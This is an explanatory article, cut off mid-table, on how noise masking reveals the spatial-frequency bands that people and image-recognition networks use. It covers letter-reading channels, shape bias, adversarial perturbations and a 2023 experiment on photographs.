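# Measuring the Spatial-Frequency Bands That Humans and Neural Networks Use to Recognize Objects

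## Spatial frequency, visual noise, shape bias and adversarial attack

Object recognition is the ability to name what is in a scene, such as a dog, a chair, or the letter R. People do it in a fraction of a second, and neural networks now do it well too. Any picture contains information at many levels of detail, from the broad layout of light and dark to single hairs, and observers don't have to use all of it. Which level of detail do people and neural networks use to recognize an object?

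To find out which level of detail people use to recognize objects, vision scientists add visual noise at one level at a time and see when recognition fails. This method showed that people rely on a narrow band of detail to recognize letters. The same test works on neural networks, so researchers can compare them with people. They can then ask whether a difference in the detail used explains why many networks go by texture where people go by shape, and why tiny changes to a picture can make a network misname it.

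### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across space. The simplest pattern is a grating, a row of light and dark stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. One light stripe and the dark stripe next to it make one cycle, so a grating with ten such pairs across the image has a frequency of 10 cycles per image.

Image-recognition networks usually take inputs 224 pixels wide. In a photograph of that width showing a tabby cat on a pale sofa, the low frequencies, up to perhaps 5 cycles per image, carry the dark mass of the body, its position and its rough proportions. The ears, legs and muzzle fall in the middle range. For example, an ear 8 pixels wide is half of a 16-pixel cycle, and 224 divided by 16 is 14 cycles per image. Stripes 4 pixels wide correspond to 28 cycles per image, and whiskers and single hairs, a pixel or two wide, correspond to between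 56 and 112.

An octave is a doubling of frequency. The bands from 14 to 28 and from 56 to 112 cycles per image are therefore each one octave wide, although the second spans four times as many cycles per image.

Fourier analysis breaks any picture down into a sum of gratings, each with its own frequency, orientation, strength and position. The Fourier spectrum records how strong the gratings are at each frequency. In natural images strength falls roughly as one over frequency, a regularity that Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, build into their calculations. Power, the square of strength, then falls as one over frequency squared. But a higher octave also takes in more gratings, and the two effects cancel:

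$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{1}{u^2}\, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi \ln 2$$

Every octave of a typical photograph has about the same power, so an observer who favours one octave does not do so simply because the photograph has more power there.

A filter weakens some frequencies and leaves others unchanged. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse ones, which blurs the image, a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, and a band-pass filter keeps a range in between.

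### The 112-cycle limit and the size of the picture

The number of pixels limits how fine a pattern a digital picture can hold. One cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so 224 pixels hold at most 112 cycles along each axis. If a grating of 150 cycles is drawn across 224 pixels, the pixels sample it too sparsely and show a coarser pattern of 74 cycles. Diagonal patterns can have higher frequencies. A checkerboard of single pixels has 112 cycles in each direction, which combine to about 158 along the diagonal. Shrinking a picture acts as a low-pass filter because it leaves fewer pixels, so a 64-pixel copy of the cat holds at most 32 cycles along each axis.

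The limit affects how to read a central experiment. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested people and networks on 224-pixel images. They label their finest band of noise 112 cycles per image, and their supplement places that noise between 112 and 224 cycles. However, a 224-pixel image cannot carry frequencies above 112 cycles along either axis. The highest octave that fits is 56 to 112 cycles, so the label may mark the band's upper edge rather than its centre.

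Cycles per image leaves out how large the picture looks to a viewer. For that, vision scientists use cycles per degree of visual angle, where the angle is the one the picture takes up at the eye:

$$\text{cycles per degree} = \frac{\text{cycles per image}}{\text{picture width in degrees}}$$

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), people viewed 224-pixel images from 107 centimetres, where each image was 3 degrees wide. At that distance, 28 cycles per image is about 9 cycles per degree, and the 112-cycle limit is about 37 cycles per degree. Halving the distance widens the image to about 6 degrees and halves both cycles-per-degree values, but doesn't change the cycles per image. Comparisons between people and networks use cycles per image because a network has no viewing distance.

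### Noise, thresholds and the ideal observer

Visual noise is random variation in brightness, like the snow on an untuned television. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation sets the strength of the noise. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a standard deviation of 0.16 changes about two thirds of the pixels by less than 0.16, and about one in twenty by more than 0.32. White noise has the same power density at all frequencies, and a band-pass filter can confine it to a single octave.

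Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, define contrast at each point of a pattern as the difference between the brightness there and the background's, divided by the background's. Lowering a photograph's contrast pulls every pixel towards grey. Subramanian and colleagues cut the contrast of their photographs to 20 percent because strong noise on a full-contrast picture would push many pixels past black or white, and clipping them would make the noise no longer Gaussian.

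A threshold is the stimulus strength at which an observer reaches a set level of performance. Experimenters read it off a psychometric curve, which plots accuracy against strength. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the general form as

$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the stimulus and $F$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guessing rate $\gamma$ is one over the number of choices, or about 6 percent with sixteen buttons. The lapse rate $\lambda$ allows for blinks and slips of the finger. In Wichmann and Hill's worked example, even one slip in 300 trials nearly halves the fitted slope if the experimenter forces the curve to end at 100 percent.

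When accuracy is plotted against noise strength, it falls from near-perfect to chance. The noise threshold is the noise strength at which accuracy falls to the criterion, which Subramanian and colleagues set at 50 percent correct. A low noise threshold means high sensitivity to noise, because a little noise is enough to impair recognition. In many studies of letters, the experimenter instead fixes the noise and raises the letter's contrast until the reader reaches a criterion such as 64 percent correct. In those studies, a high contrast threshold means that the noise impaired recognition.

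Poor performance may be the observer's fault or the picture's. To separate the two, researchers calculate what an ideal observer would do. This is a computer program that makes the best possible use of all the information in the stimulus, so its threshold is the lowest that any observer could reach. *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours*, a study of face identification, gives the rule for white noise. The program holds clean views $T_{ij}$ of every candidate $i$, compares the noisy picture $R$ with each of them pixel by pixel, and picks the candidate with the largest value of

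$$\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert R - T_{ij}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) P(T_{ij})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $P(T_{ij})$ is how often that view occurs. With one equally likely view per candidate, this comes down to choosing the closest match.

Pelli and Farell then express human ability as efficiency, the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the extra energy a person needs because of the noise. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast. If the ideal observer needs a contrast of 2 percent and a person needs 6 percent, and the person's threshold without noise is negligible, efficiency is one ninth, or about 11 percent.

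The ideal observer also shows which bands contain useful information. If noise in a band does not affect its performance, that band contained nothing relevant to the task. If the noise lowers the ideal observer's performance but not a person's, the band contained useful information that the person was not using. The calculation is feasible for an alphabet, but experiments on natural images mostly have to do without it because nobody can list every possible photograph of a dog.

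### The networks and their sixteen categories

An image-recognition network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture, then slides more filters across the results in each successive layer. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a standard choice for experiments. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the processing of every other patch.

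Most of the networks in these experiments learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are more specific than the names people normally use, such as "German shepherd" instead of "dog". *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) therefore introduced a coarser version with sixteen everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). People answer by clicking one of sixteen buttons. For a network, the researchers added up the probabilities of the fine categories within each coarse one and chose the coarse category with the largest total. Subramanian and colleagues used the average instead, which doesn't favor a coarse category for containing more fine ones.

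### Shape bias

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognize objects by shape or by texture. In an ordinary photograph both cues indicate the same object, so the researchers used style transfer to make images in which the cues conflict, such as one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. They made five images for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280, and excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

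Ten people viewed each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on the category they saw. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape-or-texture decisions that follow shape. Suppose an observer sees 100 images that combine a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, and answers "cat" to 60, "elephant" to 20, and something else to the rest. The last 20 answers do not count, so shape bias is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Wolff and colleagues point out that the score ignores accuracy. A network whose answers matched the shape in three images and neither shape nor texture in the other 97 would score 1, the maximum.

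People had a shape bias of 0.96 in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, while the four convolutional networks scored between 0.17 and 0.43, with ResNet-50 at 0.22. Subramanian and colleagues use 0.99 for the human shape bias, but the difference between the two human figures is negligible compared with the gap between people and the networks. When the experimenters told another group of people to ignore shape and report texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

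### Adversarial attack and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often invisible to people, that is computed to make a network misclassify the image. Researchers usually compute one with projected gradient descent. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this method both as an attack and as part of training.

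Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture $x$ to raise the loss for its true label $y$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$ to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the answer worse, then moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ brings any change that has left the allowed set $S$ back into it, and the attacker repeats the process.

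The attack size sets the limits of $S$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, no pixel value may change by more than a set amount. Subramanian and colleagues used 0.1 on the scale from black to white, with at most 32 steps, and repeated the test with a more common setting, 4/255 and 20 steps, which allows less than a sixth of the change. An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two kinds of size are not interchangeable, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing every one by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ size of about 39.

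Adversarial robustness is a network's accuracy on images attacked with full knowledge of its weights, so it is hard to interpret unless the attack and its size are reported. The measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better attack might find a perturbation that this one missed. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust projected gradient descent, since it reached similar final losses when they restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image.

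Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and it still classified 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

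### Why frequency might explain both

Fur, bark and elephant skin are mostly fine, repeated detail, while an animal's proportions remain visible under a good deal of blur. A network that uses higher frequencies than people do could therefore use texture as a cue, and might well come to prefer it to shape. It would also be vulnerable to attack, because a perturbation confined to frequencies that people do not use could change the network's answer without changing a person's. Subramanian and colleagues measured the bands with both possibilities in mind. They cite earlier evidence that adversarial perturbations have most of their power at high frequencies, and that people use higher frequencies when they tell textures apart.

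The hypothesis has two weaknesses even before any test. First, a sharp outline contains both high and low frequencies, so shape and texture do not divide neatly by frequency. Second, an attacker who knows the network's weights can target whatever band it uses. Matching the human band would protect the network against perturbations outside that band, but would not by itself protect it against those inside.

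## How noise masking revealed the band people use to read letters

### From tones to gratings

The idea of using noise masking to find a filter came from research on hearing. In 1940 Harvey Fletcher, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, played people a pure tone together with noise in a band of frequencies around it, and measured the threshold, which is how loud the tone had to be for them to hear it. He then widened the noise band while keeping its power density the same. The threshold rose until the band reached a certain width, then stayed level even though the total noise power kept growing. Fletcher concluded that people hear a tone through a filter tuned to its frequency, and that noise outside the filter doesn't make the tone harder to hear. The width at which the threshold levels off is the width of the filter, which he named the critical band.

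Fergus Campbell and John Robson reached a similar conclusion about vision in 1968, without using noise. They measured the lowest contrast at which people could see a grating, and compared smooth sine-wave stripes with the hard-edged stripes of a square wave. A square wave of contrast $c$ and frequency $f$ is a sum of sine waves:

$$\frac{4c}{\pi}\left[\sin(2\pi f x) + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin(2\pi\, 3f x) + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin(2\pi\, 5f x) + \dots\right]$$

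The first component has 4/π, or about 1.27, times the contrast of the square wave. A person who needs a contrast of 1 percent to see the sine wave can see the square wave at about 0.79 percent, where its first component reaches 1 percent. Campbell and Robson found this relation for all but the coarsest gratings, so the weaker components did not help people see these gratings. People could tell the square wave from a sine wave only when the contrast was high enough for the component at $3f$ to reach its own threshold.

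Campbell and Robson proposed that vision has many filters working in parallel, each with its own narrow range of frequencies and its own threshold. A single detector for all frequencies would have responded to the stripes as a whole, including their sharp edges. Results from masking experiments fit the idea of separate filters. Legge and Foley (1980), in *Contrast masking in human vision*, summarize experiments in which a strong grating hid a weaker one. For gratings of medium and high frequency, the weaker one was hardest to see when both had the same frequency, and became easier to see as their frequencies moved apart.

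It wasn't obvious that people would read letters with the same filters they use to see gratings. Seeing a grating only requires telling a pattern from a blank screen, whereas reading a letter requires choosing one of 26 learned categories, and a letter has components at many frequencies. In *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, Solomon and Pelli (1994) tested whether the same filters are used, with a method adapted from hearing research.

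### How masking measures a filter

Critical-band masking treats the reader as a linear filter followed by a decision. The filter multiplies the power at each frequency $f$ by a gain $G(f)$, which is 1 at the frequency it passes best and falls toward 0 on both sides. The reader can name the letter once the filtered letter's energy reaches a fixed multiple of the filtered noise's power. Some of that noise arises in the visual system, so even a letter on a clean background needs some contrast.

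Let $N(f)$ be the power density of the noise on the screen and $n_0$ the internal noise. The threshold energy of the letter is then

$$E = c\left[n_0 + \int_0^\infty G(f)\,N(f)\,2\pi f\,df\right]$$

The constant $c$ combines the required signal-to-noise ratio with the share of the letter's energy that the filter passes. The factor $2\pi f$ appears because two-dimensional noise contains more gratings at higher frequencies. Without noise on the screen, the threshold is $E_0 = c\,n_0$. The threshold elevation, which Pelli and Farell write as $E^* = E - E_0$, is proportional to the noise power that the filter passes.

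Now let the experimenter use low-pass noise, with constant density $N$ up to a cutoff $f_c$ and nothing above it. Raising the cutoff a little adds a thin slice of noise at $f_c$, and the threshold rises according to how much of that slice the filter passes. Differentiating the elevation with respect to the cutoff therefore gives the gain:

$$G(f_c) = \frac{1}{2\pi c N f_c}\,\frac{dE^*_{\text{low}}}{df_c}$$

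High-pass noise, which contains only frequencies above its cutoff, gives the same formula with a minus sign, because raising the cutoff removes noise instead of adding it. The two kinds of noise provide separate measurements of the same filter.

The invented thresholds below show the calculation. The letter needs 1 unit of energy without noise and 40 units in white noise.

| Cutoff (cycles per letter) | Threshold in low-pass noise | Threshold in high-pass noise | Sum of the two elevations |
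|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 39 |
| 2 | 4 | 37 | 39 |
| 4 | 28 | 13 | 39 |
| 8 | 40 | 1 | 39 |

For an imaginary reader in low-pass noise, raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 cycles per letter adds 3 units to the threshold, raising it from 2 to 4 adds 24, and raising it from 4 to 8 adds 12. Each octave contains four times as much noise power as the one below it, so the rises are divided by 3, 12 and 48 to make them comparable. This gives 1, 2 and 0.25, so the average gains in the three octaves, relative to the largest, are 0.5, 1 and 0.125. This reader uses mainly the octave from 2 to 4 cycles per letter, and noise below 1 or above 8 has no effect. With real data, experimenters fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the thresholds and differentiate the curve, because differences between noisy measurements would be very unreliable.

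The last column contains a check on the method. Low-pass and high-pass noise with the same cutoff together make up white noise, so if the reader always uses the same filter, their two elevations must add up to the elevation in white noise:

$$E^*_{\text{low}}(f_c) + E^*_{\text{high}}(f_c) = E^*_{\text{white}}$$

### One channel for many alphabets

Solomon and Pelli found that people use the same filter to name letters as to detect gratings. In their account, a single channel limits the reading of letters of any given size, although vision has many channels.

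Later papers give somewhat different numbers for this channel. *Discriminability Measures for Predicting Readability* puts it between 1.5 and 6 cycles per letter, a width of two octaves. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) also give about two octaves in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, while Oruç, Landy and Pelli give 1.5 octaves in a 2005 conference poster, *Masking reveals channels for second-order letters*. The widths may differ partly because researchers define the channel's edges differently. If the gain curve is a bell curve on an octave scale, a channel 1.5 octaves wide at half its maximum power gain is 2.1 octaves wide at half its maximum amplitude gain, because power is the square of amplitude.

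In *The role of spatial frequency channels in letter identification* (2002), Najib Majaj, Denis Pelli and colleagues extended the measurements. They tested Sloan (the block capitals of eye charts), Bookman (an ordinary book font), Künstler (an ornate script) and Chinese characters, at sizes from 0.1 to 55 degrees of visual angle. In every case, masking revealed a single channel, 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide.

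The position of the channel did change, and one measurement of the letters was enough to predict it. Majaj and colleagues drew a horizontal line through each letter, counted the strokes it crossed, and divided by the letter's width in degrees. A line through the middle of an N, for example, crosses three strokes. The average over the alphabet is the stroke frequency, in strokes per degree. They found that

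$$\frac{f_{\text{channel}}}{10} = \left(\frac{f_{\text{stroke}}}{10}\right)^{2/3}$$

where both frequencies are per degree of visual angle. Font and alphabet affect the channel only through the number of strokes. An alphabet averaging four strokes per letter, in letters 1 degree wide, would have its channel at 5.4 cycles per degree whether the letters were Roman or Chinese.

Courier, the typewriter font, is a simpler alphabet. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, give its stroke frequency as 1.57 strokes per degree for 1-degree letters. The formula gives a channel frequency of 2.91 cycles per degree for these letters, or 2.91 cycles per letter. If the channel is 1.6 octaves wide, it runs from about 1.7 to 5.1 cycles per letter.

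### What doubling the letter does

The power of two-thirds was unexpected. If people read large and small letters in the same way, the channel should stay at the same number of cycles per letter, so doubling a letter's size would halve the channel's frequency in cycles per degree. A 1997 conference abstract, *Letter identification is not scale invariant!*, describes this proportional relation as the expected result, but reports a two-thirds power for letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees.

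Doubling the width of a letter halves its stroke frequency. The channel frequency falls by a factor of $2^{2/3}$, or 1.59, which is two thirds of an octave. For the Courier letters it drops from 2.91 to 1.83 cycles per degree. But the letter is now 2 degrees wide, so the same channel sits at 3.67 cycles per letter, 26 percent higher than before. In general, for letters $w$ degrees wide with an average of $s$ strokes,

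$$\text{cycles per letter} = w\, f_{\text{channel}} = 10^{1/3}\, s^{2/3}\, w^{1/3}$$

Cycles per letter therefore grow as the cube root of letter size, so making a letter eight times wider doubles them. Kwon and Legge (2013) report in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* that the measurements by Majaj and colleagues range from 1.7 cycles per letter at 0.16 degrees to 7.7 at 16 degrees. A hundredfold increase in size multiplied the figure by about 4.5, close to the cube root of 100 (4.6).

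At ten strokes per degree, the formula makes the channel frequency equal to the stroke frequency, so the channel matches the spacing of whole strokes. Courier letters reach that stroke frequency only when they are less than a sixth of a degree wide. For larger letters, the channel lies above the stroke frequency, where the edges of the strokes carry more of the information. Someone reading a headline from close up therefore relies on finer features of the letters than someone reading it from across a room.

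The two-thirds power applies to ordinary sharp-edged letters, which give the reader a choice of frequencies. Band-pass filtered letters contain only a limited range of frequencies, and for these Majaj and colleagues found a proportional relation when they changed the size and kept the filter fixed in cycles per letter. Parish and Sperling (1991) had used filtered letters of this kind in *Object spatial frequencies, retinal spatial frequencies, noise, and the efficiency of letter discrimination*. They found that viewing distance made no difference to performance, which seemed to support the proportional relation.

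### Useful information outside the channel

Letters differ from one another over many octaves, so it is surprising that people identify them through a narrow channel. Kwon and Legge point out that people can name 80 percent of letters correctly after a low-pass filter has removed most of the detail finer than 0.9 cycles per letter. That cutoff is well below the channel for ordinary print or the 1-degree Courier letters. Parish and Sperling compared people with an ideal observer in separate bands and found the highest human efficiency, 42 percent, at 1.5 cycles per letter, which is also below the middle of the channel for most letter sizes.

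An ideal observer identifying letters in white noise would use every frequency at which the letters differ, giving the most weight to low frequencies, where they differ most. As Young and Smithson recount, the ideal observer Solomon and Pelli calculated behaved like a low-pass filter, whereas the human filter falls off at both low and high frequencies. Low-frequency noise would therefore impair the ideal observer considerably but hardly affect people. The loss of sensitivity at low frequencies must come from the human visual system, since the stimulus contains useful information there.

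Majaj and colleagues thought this tuning arises because the letter automatically selects the channel, and readers cannot choose a different one. Chung and colleagues offered a simpler explanation based on how people's contrast sensitivity varies with spatial frequency. Contrast sensitivity, which is one divided by the threshold contrast, is highest at a few cycles per degree and declines for coarser and finer gratings. When Chung and colleagues gave an ideal observer this human sensitivity, it showed the same tuning as people, even though it had no mechanism for selecting a channel.

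The same handicap could explain why the channel moves less than an octave when a letter doubles in size. Doubling the size shifts all the information in the letter down by one octave in cycles per degree, but the sensitivity curve of the eye and brain stays fixed, so the best compromise between the two shifts by less than an octave.

Oruç and Landy, in *Letter identification*, tested this explanation by trying to remove the cause it proposed. They first showed people one of five letters for 150 milliseconds, at three sizes. The channel depended on size as Majaj and colleagues had found, both for people and for an ideal observer with human contrast sensitivity. They then added white noise to every picture, which, when strong, swamps the observer's internal noise and makes sensitivity nearly equal across frequencies. If the explanation were right, the channel should then have stayed at a constant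 number of cycles per letter. The ideal observer's channel did, but people still used different numbers of cycles per letter at different sizes, although this should have made their performance worse.

Contrast sensitivity therefore seems to explain why the habit is useful in ordinary viewing, but not why people keep it when conditions change. Oruç and Landy suggest that the visual system adapts over the long term, settling on frequencies that usually work well rather than recalculating the choice for each new picture. This is plausible, though the experiment did not follow anyone over the time such an adaptation would take to develop.

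### Whether readers switch to cleaner frequencies

The derivation assumed that the reader uses the same filter regardless of the noise, but a sensible reader might switch filters to avoid the noise. If low-pass noise covers everything below 4 cycles per letter, the detail above 4 is clean, so shifting to a higher-frequency channel would make the letter easier to read. Vision scientists call this shift off-frequency looking. Westrick, Henry and Landy (2013), in *Inconsistent channel bandwidth estimates suggest winner-take-all nonlinearity in second-order vision*, note that earlier experiments had demonstrated it in people detecting ordinary gratings.

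With off-frequency looking, the elevations in low-pass and high-pass noise would add up to less than the elevation in white noise. The reader could avoid part of the low-pass or high-pass noise, but white noise covers every band. In the invented example, the elevations at a cutoff of 4 cycles per letter were 27 and 12, for a total of 39. A reader who could switch bands might show 15 and 8, for a total of 23. The channel would also appear at a higher frequency when measured with low-pass noise than with high-pass noise, because the reader shifts away from the noise in each case.

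Majaj and colleagues found that people used the same channel in low-pass, high-pass and white noise, even after hundreds of trials. Oruç, Landy and Pelli applied the additivity test to letters that were visible only because their texture differed in contrast, but not in average brightness, from the texture around them. They also found that people did not switch channels, and one S-shaped curve fitted the thresholds from both kinds of noise. The channel was 1.4 octaves wide and centred on 15.2 cycles per letter. Its centre moved to 30.9 cycles per letter when they made the texture twice as fine. Changing the viewing distance did not change the centre frequency in cycles per letter, so the two-thirds power does not hold for every kind of letter.

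But readers have little reason to switch channels when the noise is weak. When Oruç and Landy repeated the test for ordinary letters with four strengths of masking noise, people switched channels at the higher strengths. Oruç and Landy concluded that Majaj and colleagues had used noise too weak to make switching worthwhile. Readers can evidently change channels, which counts against the claim that the letter alone determines the channel. The channel widths that Majaj and colleagues measured may still be sound, since weak noise leaves readers in their usual channel. Strong noise could distort the estimate by making them switch.

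The method can also fail for a reason unrelated to switching. Westrick and colleagues measured three people's thresholds for gratings made of texture contrast. The thresholds kept rising as the researchers added noise at frequencies far above the grating's, and the fitted channels were 2.2 to 3.6 octaves wide in one person. The channels also stayed in much the same place when the grating's frequency changed. Taken alone, these results would mean that vision has no tuned filters for such patterns, but when the same researchers had people detect a texture grating and also judge its frequency, they calculated widths of 1 to 1.5 octaves. They suspect that vision picks out the strongest response and suppresses the others before the person decides. Because that step is not linear, thresholds would no longer measure the noise power passing through one filter, and the masking curve could be very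 wide even if the filter is not.

### Blur and background noise

The channel can also depend on blur, which removes fine detail before the visual system can use it. Young and Smithson tested three optical faults of the eye: defocus; coma, which smears a point to one side like a comet's tail; and secondary astigmatism, a more complicated distortion. Each fault was equivalent in overall size to about 2.7 dioptres of defocus with a pupil 2.5 millimetres wide. They calculated the blurred image of each 1-degree Courier letter in advance and displayed it through a small aperture, so that the observer's own eye added almost no blur. They then masked the letters with noise in bands one octave wide, centred at frequencies from 1 to 14 cycles per degree.

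When letters were blurred, the most harmful noise lay at lower frequencies than it did for sharp letters. To fit the measured thresholds, Young and Smithson had to move the channel in their model to lower frequencies as well. The thresholds they calculated for an unchanged channel, with blur only weakening its upper half, did not match the measurements. The observers shifted their channel even though the type of blur changed from one trial to the next, which suggests that the shift does not take long practice.

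Blur also swaps light and dark at some frequencies, which produces contours that the original letter does not have. When Young and Smithson covered these frequencies with an extra half-octave of noise around 11 cycles per degree, the measured channel changed again. The false contours seem to interfere with reading even though they lie well above the frequencies that people mainly use.

Noise can also shift the channel, which is a problem for a method that uses noise to measure it. In their introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, Allard, Faubert and Pelli mention the suggestion that people process noisy pictures differently, so a filter measured in noise may not be the one they use without it. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014) compared the channel with and without noise in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*. Three of the researchers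 served as observers, and the letters were ten Sloan capitals between about 0.7 and 5.3 degrees high. To measure the channel without noise, they filtered the letters and showed them on a plain background. They also measured it with filtered letters in white noise and with unfiltered letters in filtered noise.

For letters 1.3 degrees high, the channel was centred on 2.6 cycles per letter on the plain background, 2.2 in white noise and 3.2 in filtered noise. Its width varied more, from 0.67 octaves on the plain background to 1.1 in white noise and 2.1 in filtered noise. Hall and colleagues placed the channel's edges where the threshold was halfway between its lowest value and its value at the centre of the band. For the largest letters, white noise raised the centre frequency by a factor of 1.75. They attribute the rise to the coarse components of the noise, which hide the coarse components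 of a large letter and make the letter's edges more useful for identifying it.

The exact factors are uncertain because there were only three observers, all authors. But all three showed the same pattern, and the differences between conditions are large compared with those between observers. A figure such as 1.6 octaves applies to reading letters in noise of a particular kind and strength. The band may well be narrower on a clean page, and it probably lies somewhat lower for large print.

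### Faces and unfamiliar shapes

Letters are a recent invention, and most adults have read millions of them, so the dependence on size might be peculiar to reading. Oruç and Barton (2010) tested this in *Critical frequencies in the perception of letters, faces, and novel shapes* by using critical-band masking on letters, mirror-image letters, shapes the observers had never seen, and upright and upside-down faces.

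The channel depended on size for the letters, the mirror-image letters and the new shapes, so the effect requires neither practice nor literacy. It also depended on size for upside-down faces. But with upright faces, people used nearly the same number of cycles per face at different sizes, especially at the sizes faces appear in ordinary conversation. An upside-down face has the same spatial frequencies as an upright one, so the difference must lie in how people process them. Oruç and Barton think upright faces may have a special status in vision.

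In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), seven people recognized everyday objects in photographs using a channel about 1.5 octaves wide. Its centre frequency followed a two-thirds power law, as it does for letters.

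## The band people use for objects in photographs

When Subramanian and colleagues adapted critical-band masking to photographs in 2023, they expected people to use a wider band for photographs than for letters, because photographs vary far more. Letters on a page have similar sizes and strokes and a plain background, so one narrow band could plausibly serve for all of them. But one photograph of a dog may show the whole animal on a lawn, which has detail of its own, and another may show only a muzzle.

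### The 2023 experiment

The researchers took 1,100 photographs from the sixteen everyday categories of ImageNet, about 70 from each. They cropped every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, converted it to greyscale because noise is hard to define for colour images, and lowered its contrast to 20 percent.

They then filtered Gaussian noise into seven bands with a Laplacian pyramid. This procedure blurs an image and subtracts the blurred copy from the original, which leaves roughly the finest octave of detail. It then shrinks the blurred copy to half its width and repeats the step to extract the next octave down. They labelled the bands 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. In each band they used four strengths of noise, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 on the scale from black to white. Including pictures without noise, there were 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 conditions.

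Noise of a given strength had the same power in every band. A typical photograph also has about the same power in every octave, so the ratio of picture power to noise power was roughly the same whichever band the noise was in. If the pixels of a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.25 at full contrast, they have a standard deviation of 0.05 after the contrast reduction. The strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.16, has about ten times the power of that whole reduced-contrast picture.

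Fourteen people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The session lasted about an hour and paid 20 dollars. On each trial, the observer clicked on a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture with sixteen category buttons below it, and chose a category with no time limit. Observers completed 50 practice trials with feedback, then five blocks of 210 trials without it. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who scored below 50 percent on the pictures without noise.

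Fourteen observers is a small sample for an online experiment, where samples of more than 100 are common. Subramanian and colleagues considered it sufficient because the observers differed so little from one another. But each observer saw only about 30 pictures for each combination of band and strength, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points if true accuracy is 50 percent. The experiment used one fixed set of images, which suggests that all observers saw the same pictures in the same noise. If so, adding observers would only partly reduce this error. A condition that happened to contain hard photographs would have been hard for everyone, and the agreement between observers would not reveal the problem.

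### From accuracy to a curve

For each band, the researchers looked for the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. They did not estimate it to a value between the tested strengths. Instead they assigned each threshold to one of five levels:

| Noise threshold | above 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each step up the scale halves the noise needed to spoil recognition, so a high level means high sensitivity. They also numbered the bands from 0 for the coarsest to 6 for the finest, and fitted a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the seven levels:

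$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $x$ is the number of the band, $A$ is the height of the curve, $\mu$ is the position of its peak, and $\sigma$ sets its width. Three properties of the channel follow from the fit:

$$\text{centre frequency} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$$

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$$

$$\text{peak noise sensitivity} = 2^{A-4}$$

The bandwidth is the full width of the curve at half its height. Neighbouring bands are an octave apart, so a distance of 1 along $x$ is one octave.

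Subramanian and colleagues obtained $A = 4.00$, $\mu = 4.50$ and $\sigma = 0.42$ for the averaged human data. The centre frequency is 1.75 × 2^4.5, or 39.6 cycles per image. The bandwidth is 2 × 0.42 × 1.18, or 1.00 octave when calculated with the unrounded $\sigma$. Peak noise sensitivity is 2^0, or 1.

These values also allow a calculation of the levels behind the curve. It has a height of 2 at the bands labelled 28 and 56, and practically 0 at the others:

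| Band label (cycles per image) | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band number $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
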